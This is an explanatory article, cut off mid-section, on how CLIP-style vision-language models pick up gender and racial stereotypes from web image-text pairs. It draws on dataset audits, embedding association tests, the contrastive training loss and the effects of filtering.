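# Do vision-language models learn human cultural associations from image-text pairs?

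## What does it mean for a vision-language model to learn a human association?

Vision-language models are neural networks that process images and text together. People use them to search photo collections by description, ask questions about pictures and steer image generators. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of images, each paired with the text that appeared beside it on the web. The models reproduce many associations that psychologists have measured in people, such as flowers with pleasantness and men with careers.

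OpenAI released the vision-language model CLIP in 2021, and other groups have since trained their own versions. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) gave one of these versions photographs of people at work and a list of 42 occupations to choose from. The model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors "nurse", against 39.4% of the male doctors. It correctly labelled only 13.4% of the female doctors and 37.2% of the male doctors. It also made the reverse error, labelling 20.1% of the male nurses "doctor" but only 3.1% of the female nurses. The doctors included 179 women and 180 men, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 39 percentage points in how often they were labelled "nurse". Relative to "doctor", the word "nurse" is closer in this model to photographs of women than to photographs of men.

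The training text is an obvious possible source of the association. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for captions that contain both "nurse" and a gendered pronoun. They found 18,742, and in 69.0% of them the pronoun was female. (The model in the doctor test learned from LAION-2B, a larger successor.) A model could have learned the association directly from such captions, but the match between the two doesn't establish that the captions caused it. Most nurses are women, so almost any source of information about nurses would lean the same way. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly assumed the connection between training data and model bias without measuring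 it.

### Image-text pairs and the two types of model

An image-text pair is an image and the text found with it, called a "caption" here. The caption is usually alt text, a short description that web authors write into a page's code, partly for readers who cannot see the picture. Dataset creators gather the pairs automatically. LAION-400M's creators started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, kept the pairs whose text and image seemed to match, and removed duplicates and low-quality entries. For the original CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs by searching for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. Later CLIP models were trained on collections of 12 million to 5 billion pairs, according to Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues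 (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*.

A model cannot compare a photograph with a sentence directly. It first turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the position of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The part of the network that computes the embedding is the encoder. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes the idea for single words: each word becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space, and words with similar meanings lie close together. To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

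$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. Two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two that point in opposite directions have −1. For example, the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3).

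CLIP is a contrastive model with one encoder for images and one for text, and both place their embeddings in the same space. During training, the model receives batches of 32,768 image-text pairs and has to match each image with its own caption rather than the 32,767 others. Each adjustment moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch, by an amount that depends on a formula called the contrastive loss. No one labels the images for this purpose, and the task isn't defined in terms of gender or occupation. After training, anyone can make a classifier by writing a few labels and having the model pick the one whose embedding is nearest to that of a photograph. In a test of this kind, the model labeled the doctors as nurses.

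A multimodal language model connects an image encoder to a language model to produce text about images. Hamidieh and colleagues explain that LLaVA's developers, for example, kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a language model to work with it. The language model is a second possible source of associations, because it has already learned from a great deal of text without pictures.

Associations are also harder to identify in such a model because its answers can differ from what its internal representations suggest. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compares the two for images that leave a person's gender unclear. For nurses and makeup artists, both leaned female. For a florist, one model's answer mentioned the female stereotype of the job but still gave "male" as its guess. Other occupations also had female-leaning internal representations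 but male answers, and none had the reverse.

### Stereotypes, harmless links and facts

An association here is a model's tendency to treat a group or a visual feature as closer to one concept than to another. In the doctor test, the model often confused doctors of both sexes with nurses, and it labeled even the male doctors "nurse" slightly more often than "doctor". The gender association is therefore the difference between how the model labeled the women and how it labeled the men.

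An association can meet this definition without being harmful or false. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, distinguish morally neutral associations, such as the preference for flowers over insects, from problematic ones about race or gender and from those that simply reflect how men and women are distributed across careers. Hamidieh and colleagues found a harmful association when they compared words with photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender. In one version of CLIP, "terrorist" was the crime-related word most strongly tied to Middle Eastern faces. The photographs showed little besides faces, so nothing in them could have justified the word.

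Stereotypes are harder to distinguish from accurate statistics. A 2015 study cited in *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) found that women made up 11% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives. Yet when Hamidieh and colleagues counted LAION-400M captions containing "CEO" and a gendered pronoun, 25.8% had a female pronoun, which is close to the workforce figure. The web can therefore exaggerate a pattern by one measure and reproduce it fairly well by another. Models need not follow the workforce closely either. *VisoGender* (2023) compares how strongly CLIP's image retrieval favours men in each occupation with men's share of that occupation in the United States, and reports only a slight positive correlation, which was not statistically significant. This result does not rule out a real connection, but it gives little support to the idea that CLIP just mirrors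 employment figures.

Accuracy about a group is a limited defence of an association, because the model can still be wrong about individuals. Most nurses are women, but the model mistook women who were doctors for nurses.

### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "CLIP learned from the web that nurses are women" contains three claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence.

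The weakest claim is that the model holds the association. Measurements of the finished model's labels, similarities or internal workings are enough to show this. Yasser and colleagues intervened in the network by replacing one attention head's output for each photograph with that head's average output over all photographs. An attention head is a small component, and the image encoder has 384 of them. The share of female doctors labeled "nurse" fell from 78.2% to 60.9%. This is causal evidence about where the association is located in the network, but it doesn't show how the association got there.

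A stronger claim is that the training data predict the association. To test it, researchers have to count something in the data and compare the counts with the model's associations over many words, because for a single word like "nurse" the two will often lean the same way by chance. Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million detected people in LAION-400M by perceived gender (gender as judged from appearance), then counted how often images of women or of men had a given word in the caption. A linear fit to these counts accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across words. That is a substantial share, but it doesn't show how CLIP learned the bias, because whatever makes "nurse" appear in captions for images of women may also shape the clothes and settings in the photographs and the other words in the captions.

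The strongest claim, called data transmission, is that the model holds an association because its image-text pairs contained it, so changing the data would change the association. The direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one on the original pairs and the other on the same pairs adjusted so that "nurse" appears equally often with men and with women. If the association shrinks in the second model, the original pairs caused at least part of it. If it stays the same, something else explains it. Such experiments are expensive, and Girrbach and colleagues point out that even studying the effect of different ways of sampling the data requires training CLIP from scratch.

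In a very loose sense, data transmission is true of CLIP almost by definition. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch, so whatever CLIP encodes about nurses must come from the image-text pairs and the way training processed them. But an association could arise from the images, the texts or the matches between them. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, found a link between men and careers in two models trained on images without captions. Bias may also pass from one word to another when the two often occur together, which a simple count of women beside the word "nurse" would miss. Anyone who wants to weaken an association by editing the data needs to know how it arose.

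### The embedding association test

Most measurements of the first claim derive from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the test, people rapidly sort words or pictures into categories. They tend to respond faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant things than when insects do, and the difference in response time is the measure of association. Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test to word embeddings that a standard algorithm had computed from web text. They replaced response times with cosine similarities and found a range of known human biases. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) then introduced a method for tracing such biases to the training text. Steed and Caliskan adapted the test to images by replacing words with photographs.

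The formula has stayed the same throughout. It uses two sets of target embeddings, *X* and *Y* (say, photographs of women and of men), and two sets of attribute embeddings, *A* and *B* (say, phrases about nurses and about doctors). Each target *w* first receives a score for how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

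The effect size *d* is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose that a model yields these similarities for four photographs. The numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Mean similarity to nurse phrases | Mean similarity to doctor phrases | Score *s* |
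|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Woman 2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Man 2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.06 |

The women's average score is 0.05 and the men's is −0.03, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.05, so *d* = 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so this looks like a very strong association between women and nursing, but four photographs are far too few to trust it. To check for chance, researchers regroup the photographs in every possible way and count how often the difference is as large as the real one. Four photographs split into two labelled pairs in only six ways. The real grouping gives the largest difference of the six, so a random grouping would match it one time in six. Because even the largest difference is not statistically significant with so few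 photographs, a non-significant result from a small set of images is poor evidence that a model has no bias.

Hamidieh and colleagues used a variant for single words. It takes the difference between a word's average similarity to one group's faces and its average similarity to everyone else's, and again divides by the standard deviation. The score for "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces was 1.05.

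Steed and Caliskan warn against comparing the size of *d* with effect sizes from people, because the human test measures the associations of individuals and the embedding test measures an aggregate over everything a model has learned. Only the direction of the effect is comparable. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models, using images, text and combinations of the two. The tests measured how flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and groups defined by race, gender and age were associated with pleasantness. Of the 3,406 results, 78.86% pointed in the human direction. People on average associate women with pleasantness more than they do men, so a human-like result for gender favours women, contrary to what a reader might expect. The tests have several weaknesses, including that the outcome depends on which words and photographs represent each concept. Even so,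 a result this broad is strong evidence that contrastive models commonly hold human-like associations.

### The bias probes of 2021

The paper that introduced CLIP was the first to study the model's associations. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace photographs and a list of labels. Fourteen named combinations of race and gender, and seven were offensive or irrelevant to a face: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces one of the four non-human labels. The rate was about 14% for Black faces and below 8% for every other group. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

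The rates of crime labels by race fit familiar stereotypes less closely. White faces received these labels most often, at 24.9%, followed by Indian faces at 24.4%, while the rate was 16.4% for Black faces and 1.3% for East Asian faces. The competing labels may be part of the reason. In a separate test of race classification, CLIP correctly classified only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of all other faces combined. If the label for a White man or woman matches many White faces poorly, those faces are more likely to receive another label on the list.

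The model's classifications also depended heavily on the list of labels. Because children had received the offensive labels especially often, Radford and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the classification again. The share of faces of children aged 3 to 9 placed in the crime-related and non-human classes dropped from 35.0% to 4.3%, although the model had not changed.

They also had CLIP match photographs of members of the United States Congress to labels from a list of 300 occupations. When they counted only labels that CLIP gave a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both sexes were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. When they used a combined list of labels from three commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached words about hair and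 appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

Radford and colleagues called these probes preliminary and named class design, the choice of labels, as a source of bias alongside the training data. But in discussing CLIP's limitations, they also wrote that the unfiltered image-text pairs result in the model learning many social biases. The probes could not support the claim that these biases came from the data, because they tested a finished model and did not compare training sets. Outsiders could not check the claim by counting captions either, because OpenAI did not release the 400 million pairs. Researchers who wanted to know what such captions contain had to use public collections like LAION-400M.

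## How do web captions encode cultural stereotypes?

An accurate caption can still contribute to a stereotype. "Surgeon at work" correctly describes a photograph of a male surgeon, but if most of the surgeons in a collection are men, the word is linked to men across the collection. Other captions add something that the picture doesn't show, such as a guess about who is in charge, or omit what the writer takes for granted. Dataset creators then discard most of the image-text pairs they find, and their selection isn't random.

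Alt text is also less descriptive than its purpose suggests. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) points out that many web authors write it to make their pages easier to find, because search engines use it to interpret images. The paper cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home page images had no alt text and 10.9% of the rest had useless text such as "blank".

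### Who is in the pictures

Girrbach and colleagues counted the people in LAION-400M by running an object detector over the 376 million images they could still download. The detector drew a box around each person it found. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. This left just under 200 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

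That is far too many for people to label, so they trained one classifier for perceived gender and another for perceived race. For gender, three multimodal language models labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The classifier learned from 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed. For race, the researchers searched the captions for countries and other terms connected with each of seven groups. The same three models then labelled people in the matching images, and the classifier learned only from the cases where they agreed.

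The finished classifiers labelled about 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women. For race, they labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" and about 28% White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. Only 17% of the images showed both men and women. Alt text describes a whole image, so when an image shows people, its alt text is usually paired with only one gender.

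The gender labels are fairly reliable. Two people checked 648 images and found none in which the classifier had confused a man with a woman, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. The race labels are less reliable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.638 between the classifier and the people and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about race, especially about who is White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The race figures also leave out everyone labelled "unclear". Those who remain may be the people whose clothes and surroundings best fit a category, which would make the collection look more stereotypical than it is.

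Another web collection shows a similar imbalance. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 35,347 people in Google Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with alt text. Of these people, 63.6% were men and 62.5% were White. There were 13,651 White men and 823 Black women.

This collection, gathered automatically from the web, is not clearly more unbalanced than MSCOCO, an older set of photographs with captions by paid annotators, although Garcia and colleagues conclude that it is. The gap between men and women was 28.5 percentage points in the web collection and 23.7 in MSCOCO, but a larger share of the people in MSCOCO had no clear gender label, which shrinks its gap. Measured by ratios, MSCOCO was more unbalanced. It had 2.0 men for every woman, against 1.8 in the web collection, and 7.5 lighter-skinned people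 for every darker-skinned one, against 5.1.

### The roles people appear in

The men and women in these photographs also do different things. In the web collection, the crowd workers judged that 42.8% of the women were posing and 5.1% were playing sport, compared with 21% and 26.9% of the men. Words like "player" and "match" will therefore appear mostly with images of men, whatever individual caption writers think about women in sport.

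Girrbach and colleagues looked for such patterns across many subjects at once. They had a multimodal language model describe every detected person and measured how strongly each topic went with each combination of gender and race. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t) = \log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

Here *P(i)* is the share of descriptions about group *i*, *P(t)* is the share about topic *t*, and *P(i,t)* is the share about both. Suppose 5% of descriptions are about one group and 2% are about gymnastics. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of descriptions would be about both. If the actual share is 0.3%, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1.

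The top topics included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, pregnancy and flowers for White women, and ageing and management for White men. Girrbach and colleagues see the generic topics for White people as a sign that the collection treats them as the default. Some other topics are hard to interpret, such as Mormonism for Latino men and hardware modding for Middle Eastern women, so individual topics deserve caution. The descriptions came from a model rather than web authors, so they are evidence of what the images show only as far as the model can be trusted not to add stereotypes.

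Photographs may carry more gender bias than text because text can more easily leave gender out. The sentence "The doctor administered the test" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but a photograph of the doctor will usually suggest one. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared images and text on a large scale in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and hired 6,392 people to judge the gender of the faces. For text, they used word embeddings computed from more than 100 billion words of Google News to measure whether each role lay closer to words like "she" and "woman" or to words like "he" and "man". Both scales ran from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

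Roles tended to lean male or female in the same way in images and text (correlation 0.5), but both male and female leanings were stronger in images. On average, roles leaned male by 0.14 in images and 0.03 in text. For 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues also compared both with official US employment figures. The average male leaning was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the workforce and 0 in text, so images overstated men's share of these jobs and text understated it.

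A share of faces and a position among word embeddings are different quantities, so any common scale for them is partly a choice. The results held under other scales, and an experiment avoided the problem. In it, 423 people searched Google for either pictures or news texts about occupations, and annotators recorded whether each result presented the worker as female, male or neither. The pictures were more strongly gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on average. People who had searched for pictures also reported slightly stronger gender associations afterwards.

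Google's ranking influenced the selection of these images, and news articles are much longer than alt text, so the exact numbers do not apply to image-text pairs, but the basic asymmetry should. A pair can associate doctors with men even when its caption has no gendered word. Hamidieh and colleagues' count of pronouns in captions containing "nurse" could not detect such pairs.

### What writers choose to mention

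A man and a woman doing the same thing may get different captions. Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sports-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, studied ManyNames, a collection of photographs, each with one object or person named by about 30 people. For one picture of a woman surfing, 16 people answered "woman" and 14 "surfer"; for one of a man surfing, 6 answered "man" and 24 "surfer". Across more than 1,700 pictures of people playing sport, sport-related names such as "surfer" made up 46% of the answers for men and boys but 35% for women and girls.

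Because everyone named the same pictures, this gap comes from the choice of words and adds to the imbalance in who is photographed, as women and girls made up only 30.2% of the people playing sport. The analysis did not control for which sport the picture showed or how obvious the sport was, so differences between the pictures could still explain part of the gap. A model trained on these names reproduced the gap on 89 test images, with 49% for males and 37% for females.

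Caption writers also add details that they cannot see. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowd workers. One photograph shows a bald man with crossed arms facing a young blond woman. Only one of the five writers kept to what was visible. Three described a conversation between a boss and a subordinate. Two of those three specified the roles, both making the woman the subordinate, and one of the two also called her "hot".

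van Miltenburg found other guesses by browsing the collection. Writers called dark-skinned people African-American even when nothing placed the photograph in the United States, and took men and women together for couples. These examples show that such guesses occur but not how common they are. Crowd workers also know nothing about the strangers they describe. Someone who posts a photograph of a colleague knows her job, so web captions may contain fewer wrong guesses.

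### What goes without saying

People rarely write down what their readers can take for granted. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, meaning in part that speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel et al., 2026) applies this idea to captions. A person who posts a photo from a match will write that they are at the game, but won't mention that 37 people are standing behind the field. Reporting bias is the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them. For instance, the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe".

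To measure what captions leave out, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B for words about position, number, time and negation, and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. They estimate that 1.7% of the captions count something visible in the image and that only 0.1% describe where one thing is in relation to another. Larger collections have the same gaps because the people who write the captions have the same habits. But when annotators were given more demanding instructions for the same photographs, they mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often.

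Linguists call "lioness" marked because its ending signals a difference from the ordinary case, "lion". People mark social groups in a similar way when they write "female surgeon" or "male nurse" but leave out the expected gender. *Marked Personas* (2023) cites earlier work finding that American texts usually mention race for people who are not White and omit it for people who are.

The Flickr30K descriptions show the same pattern on a small scale. Van Miltenburg sorted all the pictures of babies and looked for descriptions that mentioned race. At least one writer mentioned it for 4 of the 36 Black babies and 3 of the 66 Asian babies (sometimes by describing the mother), but for only 5 of the 504 White babies. The counts are low, and most of the Black and Asian babies had no description that mentioned race. But the difference between 1% for White babies and about 7% for Black and Asian babies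 combined is too large to attribute to chance.

CLIP behaves as if it had learned from captions like these. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested it on faces from the FairFace dataset, with a choice between "a photo of a person" and labels that also named a race. CLIP chose the plain label for 47.9% of the White faces and for less than 17% of the faces in each of the other groups. When the alternatives named a gender instead, it chose the plain label for 26.7% of the men and 15.2% of the women. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three sets of faces. CLIP chose the plain label for between 33% and 54% of the White faces, and in two of the sets it did so much less often for other groups.

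Markedness could also explain why CLIP often failed to recognise White faces as White in Radford and colleagues' tests. If captions seldom call anyone White, CLIP had few examples from which to learn to connect the word with faces. In the web captions that Hong and colleagues inspected, "white" and "black" mostly described clothes.

Models can sometimes learn attributes that captions usually omit. People seldom write "yellow banana", but Kamath and colleagues note that models can handle such cases because they learn "yellow" from other objects and the colour looks much the same on a banana. This is unlikely to work for race, since a white shirt and a White person's face are not the same colour. The explanation is plausible, but it remains untested without the captions CLIP was trained on.

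### Crime words and negative captions

Some captions judge the people in the picture or associate them with crime. Girrbach and colleagues collected the LAION-400M images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "suspect" and "terrorist". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels.

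| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

A change of +206% means the Middle Eastern share is about three times as large among images with crime words as in the collection overall. This fits the link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces that Hamidieh and colleagues found in CLIP.

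The person in such an image is not necessarily the criminal. A caption with the word "arrest" may accompany a picture of a police officer, a victim or an actor, and the list includes words with innocent meanings, such as "battery" and "conviction". The labels could also inflate the figure for Middle Eastern people. The race classifier was trained on images that the researchers found through words in their captions, and the three models that labelled those images may reproduce stereotypes themselves. If the classifier learned to treat uniforms or ruined streets as signs of a Middle Eastern person, it would label too many people in pictures of violence as Middle Eastern. The check on 648 images could not rule this out because it did not include a separate test of images with crime words in their captions. An increase this large probably isn't all error, but its exact size is uncertain.

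Girrbach and colleagues scored the captions with VADER, a program that rates text by the emotional value of its words. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. This difference matches the human tendency to associate women with pleasantness. Captions for Middle Eastern people were negative most often, at 40%. Other sentiment classifiers confirmed the findings.

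A caption can score as more positive without being more respectful, because compliments on a woman's looks raise the score just as praise for her work does.

### Captions in other languages

Most of this evidence comes from English captions, and people from different cultures may find different things worth mentioning. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, compared captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean for the same 3,600 photographs. They translated everything into English with GPT-4 so that the same software could extract the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in each caption. Native speakers judged that the translations preserved 98% of the important visual information.

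Captions in three languages together mentioned 46.0% more objects and 66.1% more relations between objects than the same number of captions in one language. On average, two languages shared 63.1% of their objects but only 39.5% of their relations. Speakers of different languages therefore seem to notice, or at least report, different parts of a scene.

It is harder to say how the captions differ. Ye and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which Americans tended to describe the main objects in a picture and Japanese people the relations between objects. In their own data, the Japanese captions mentioned more relations than the English ones (1.99 per image against 1.54), but also more objects (3.41 against 2.59). Captions in both languages mentioned about 0.6 relations per object, so the Japanese captions may simply have been more detailed.

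Ye and colleagues then tested whether a model picks up such differences. They fine-tuned a pretrained captioning model on 1,800 images, each time using captions from a different language translated into English. Each version did best on new captions from its own language. With captions from a Google captioning service, for instance, the version trained on Japanese captions scored 0.266 on Japanese test captions and 0.212 on English ones, while the version trained on English captions scored 0.229 on Japanese and 0.271 on English. Human-written captions showed the same pattern.

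The images were identical in every version, so the differences must have come from the captions. This is direct evidence that a model can learn how a community tends to describe images, though the evidence comes only from brief additional training on a small set. The scores measure which objects, attributes and relations a caption mentions, and Ye and colleagues did not test for stereotypes.

### Which pairs survive filtering

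The rules for choosing images can unintentionally change the gender balance of a collection. ManyNames takes its photographs from a larger collection in which 32.7% of the people with gendered names were female. Its creators limited the number of images per category to increase variety, which also raised the female share to 47.6%, Harrison and colleagues report.

CLIP is often the main filter for web collections. LAION-400M includes only pairs whose image and caption had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, as computed by OpenAI's CLIP model. Hong and colleagues applied a similar filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw web data behind the DataComp research benchmark. They kept the highest-scoring 30% and compared those pairs with the original set.

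The filter increased the number of men for every 100 women from 142 to 164 in a sample of about 11,000 single-face images labelled by Amazon's face-analysis software. Images of men passed only 3.8 percentage points more often than images of women, but that was enough to produce the change. Among children and teenagers, images of girls passed more often than images of boys, while the reverse was true for older adults. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

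The filter passed images of Black people most often, followed by those of Latino, White and Asian people, so it did not simply favour the majority. Hong and colleagues used CLIP's own embeddings to sort the faces by race, so the groups reflect CLIP's classifications and may not match how people would classify the same faces.

The filter most clearly favored English captions and Western websites. Pairs with English captions made up 35.5% of the raw collection but roughly 57% of the filtered one, because 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. This is expected from a model trained on English, but it also removes many of the captions in which people from other cultures describe the world. Among types of website, stock photo agencies had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Their pictures are often staged to illustrate a familiar idea, and their captions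 name that idea plainly so that customers can find the pictures.

The filter also seems to favour stereotypical pairings of words. Captions with the word "career" or "technology" passed more often if they mentioned a man than a woman, and the opposite was true for "queen" and "valentines". Hong and colleagues picked out the words with the widest gaps, and some of these may have appeared in little more than 100 captions, so chance probably produced part of the list, which also links "Texas" and "comfortable" with men.

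None of these comparisons proves that CLIP scored a pair lower because of who was in it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, and even an unbiased filter would keep more of those pairs. But CLIP does have gender associations, and a filter based on its similarity scores should favour pairs that match them. A new model trained on the filtered data would then learn from pairs selected partly by an older model's associations. Consistent with this, Ghate and colleagues found stronger intrinsic bias (associations in a pretrained model's representations) in models trained on filtered data.

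## How does training turn caption statistics into associations?

A contrastive model is trained only to match images with captions. If captions for women and men differ, a person's gender helps with the matching. The embeddings therefore come to reflect how often a word like "nurse" accompanies pictures of women, though the model is never given that count. The contrastive loss also gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

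### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of *N* image-text pairs (32,768 for Radford and colleagues' CLIP). The encoders compute an embedding for each image and each caption, and CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. Comparing every image with every caption produces the similarity matrix, an *N*-by-*N* table of cosine similarities. CLIP's matrix has more than a billion entries, and only the 32,768 on the diagonal are for real pairs.

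Next, the model divides every similarity by a number called the temperature, written τ. A function called softmax then turns the scaled similarities into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A low temperature magnifies small differences. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.23 and 0.22 with two others. At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP starts, the right caption gets a probability of 42%. At 0.01, it gets 84%. Training adjusts the temperature along with the rest of the model, but Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01, because training otherwise became unstable.

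The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so in this example it drops from 0.88 to 0.17. CLIP averages it over two tasks, finding the caption for each image and finding the image for each caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, the formula is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

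The first fraction is the probability of the right caption for image *i*, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption *i*. Training then adjusts both encoders slightly to lower the loss, and the mismatched pairs with the highest probabilities move apart the most.

Captions about nurses are rare in any one batch. OpenAI's search terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, with at most 20,000 pairs per term, so a batch contains on average no more than one or two pairs from the search for "nurse". The model has to find the right image for such a caption among more than 32,000 others, most of them unrelated. If most pictures of nurses show women, signs of a woman in an image help the model find the match, and the adjustment strengthens the association between those signs and the word "nurse".

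### The ideal solution

Imagine an image *x* and a set of captions. One caption is a draw from those that go with *x*, and the others are random draws from the whole collection. A caption *y* is a strong candidate for the real one if it is common with *x* but rare elsewhere, so its odds are proportional to *P(y|x)/P(y)*, where *P(y|x)* is the probability of the caption given the image. The model's own odds are proportional to *e* raised to the scaled similarity. The loss is lowest when the two agree. Taking logarithms gives:

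$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} = \ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} + c$$

The first term on the right is the PMI of the image and the caption, and *c* is a constant. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which popularised this type of loss, contains the core of the derivation. It also shows that the ideal solution does not depend on the number of mismatched examples, so larger batches would not remove the effect. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives the result in the form above for CLIP's two-way loss.

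Google's SigLIP models use a different loss, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. Instead of choosing among all the captions in a batch, the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each entry in the similarity matrix:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s_{ij}/\tau + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

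Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch, and *b* is a learned number. The change makes training easier to divide among many chips. The link to co-occurrence remains, because *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that PMI plus a constant is the ideal solution for both types of loss. For the sigmoid loss, the constant reflects how rare real pairs are. In a batch of 32,768 it is about −10.4, and Zhai and colleagues start *b* at −10 so that the model's initial predictions roughly match that rarity.

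Because of the constant, we can't tell from a single similarity, such as 0.2, whether an image and a caption go together more often than chance. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) likewise notes that the one-way version of the loss recovers the ratio of probabilities only up to an unknown factor. But the constant cancels out when one similarity is subtracted from another. Embedding association tests rely on such differences, so the theory suits them well.

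### How large is the gap for "nurse"?

Suppose women appear in 45% of the images that show a single gender, but in 90% of those with "nurse" in the caption. The 90% figure is invented, but 45% is close to women's share of the people in LAION-400M whom Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled as men or women.

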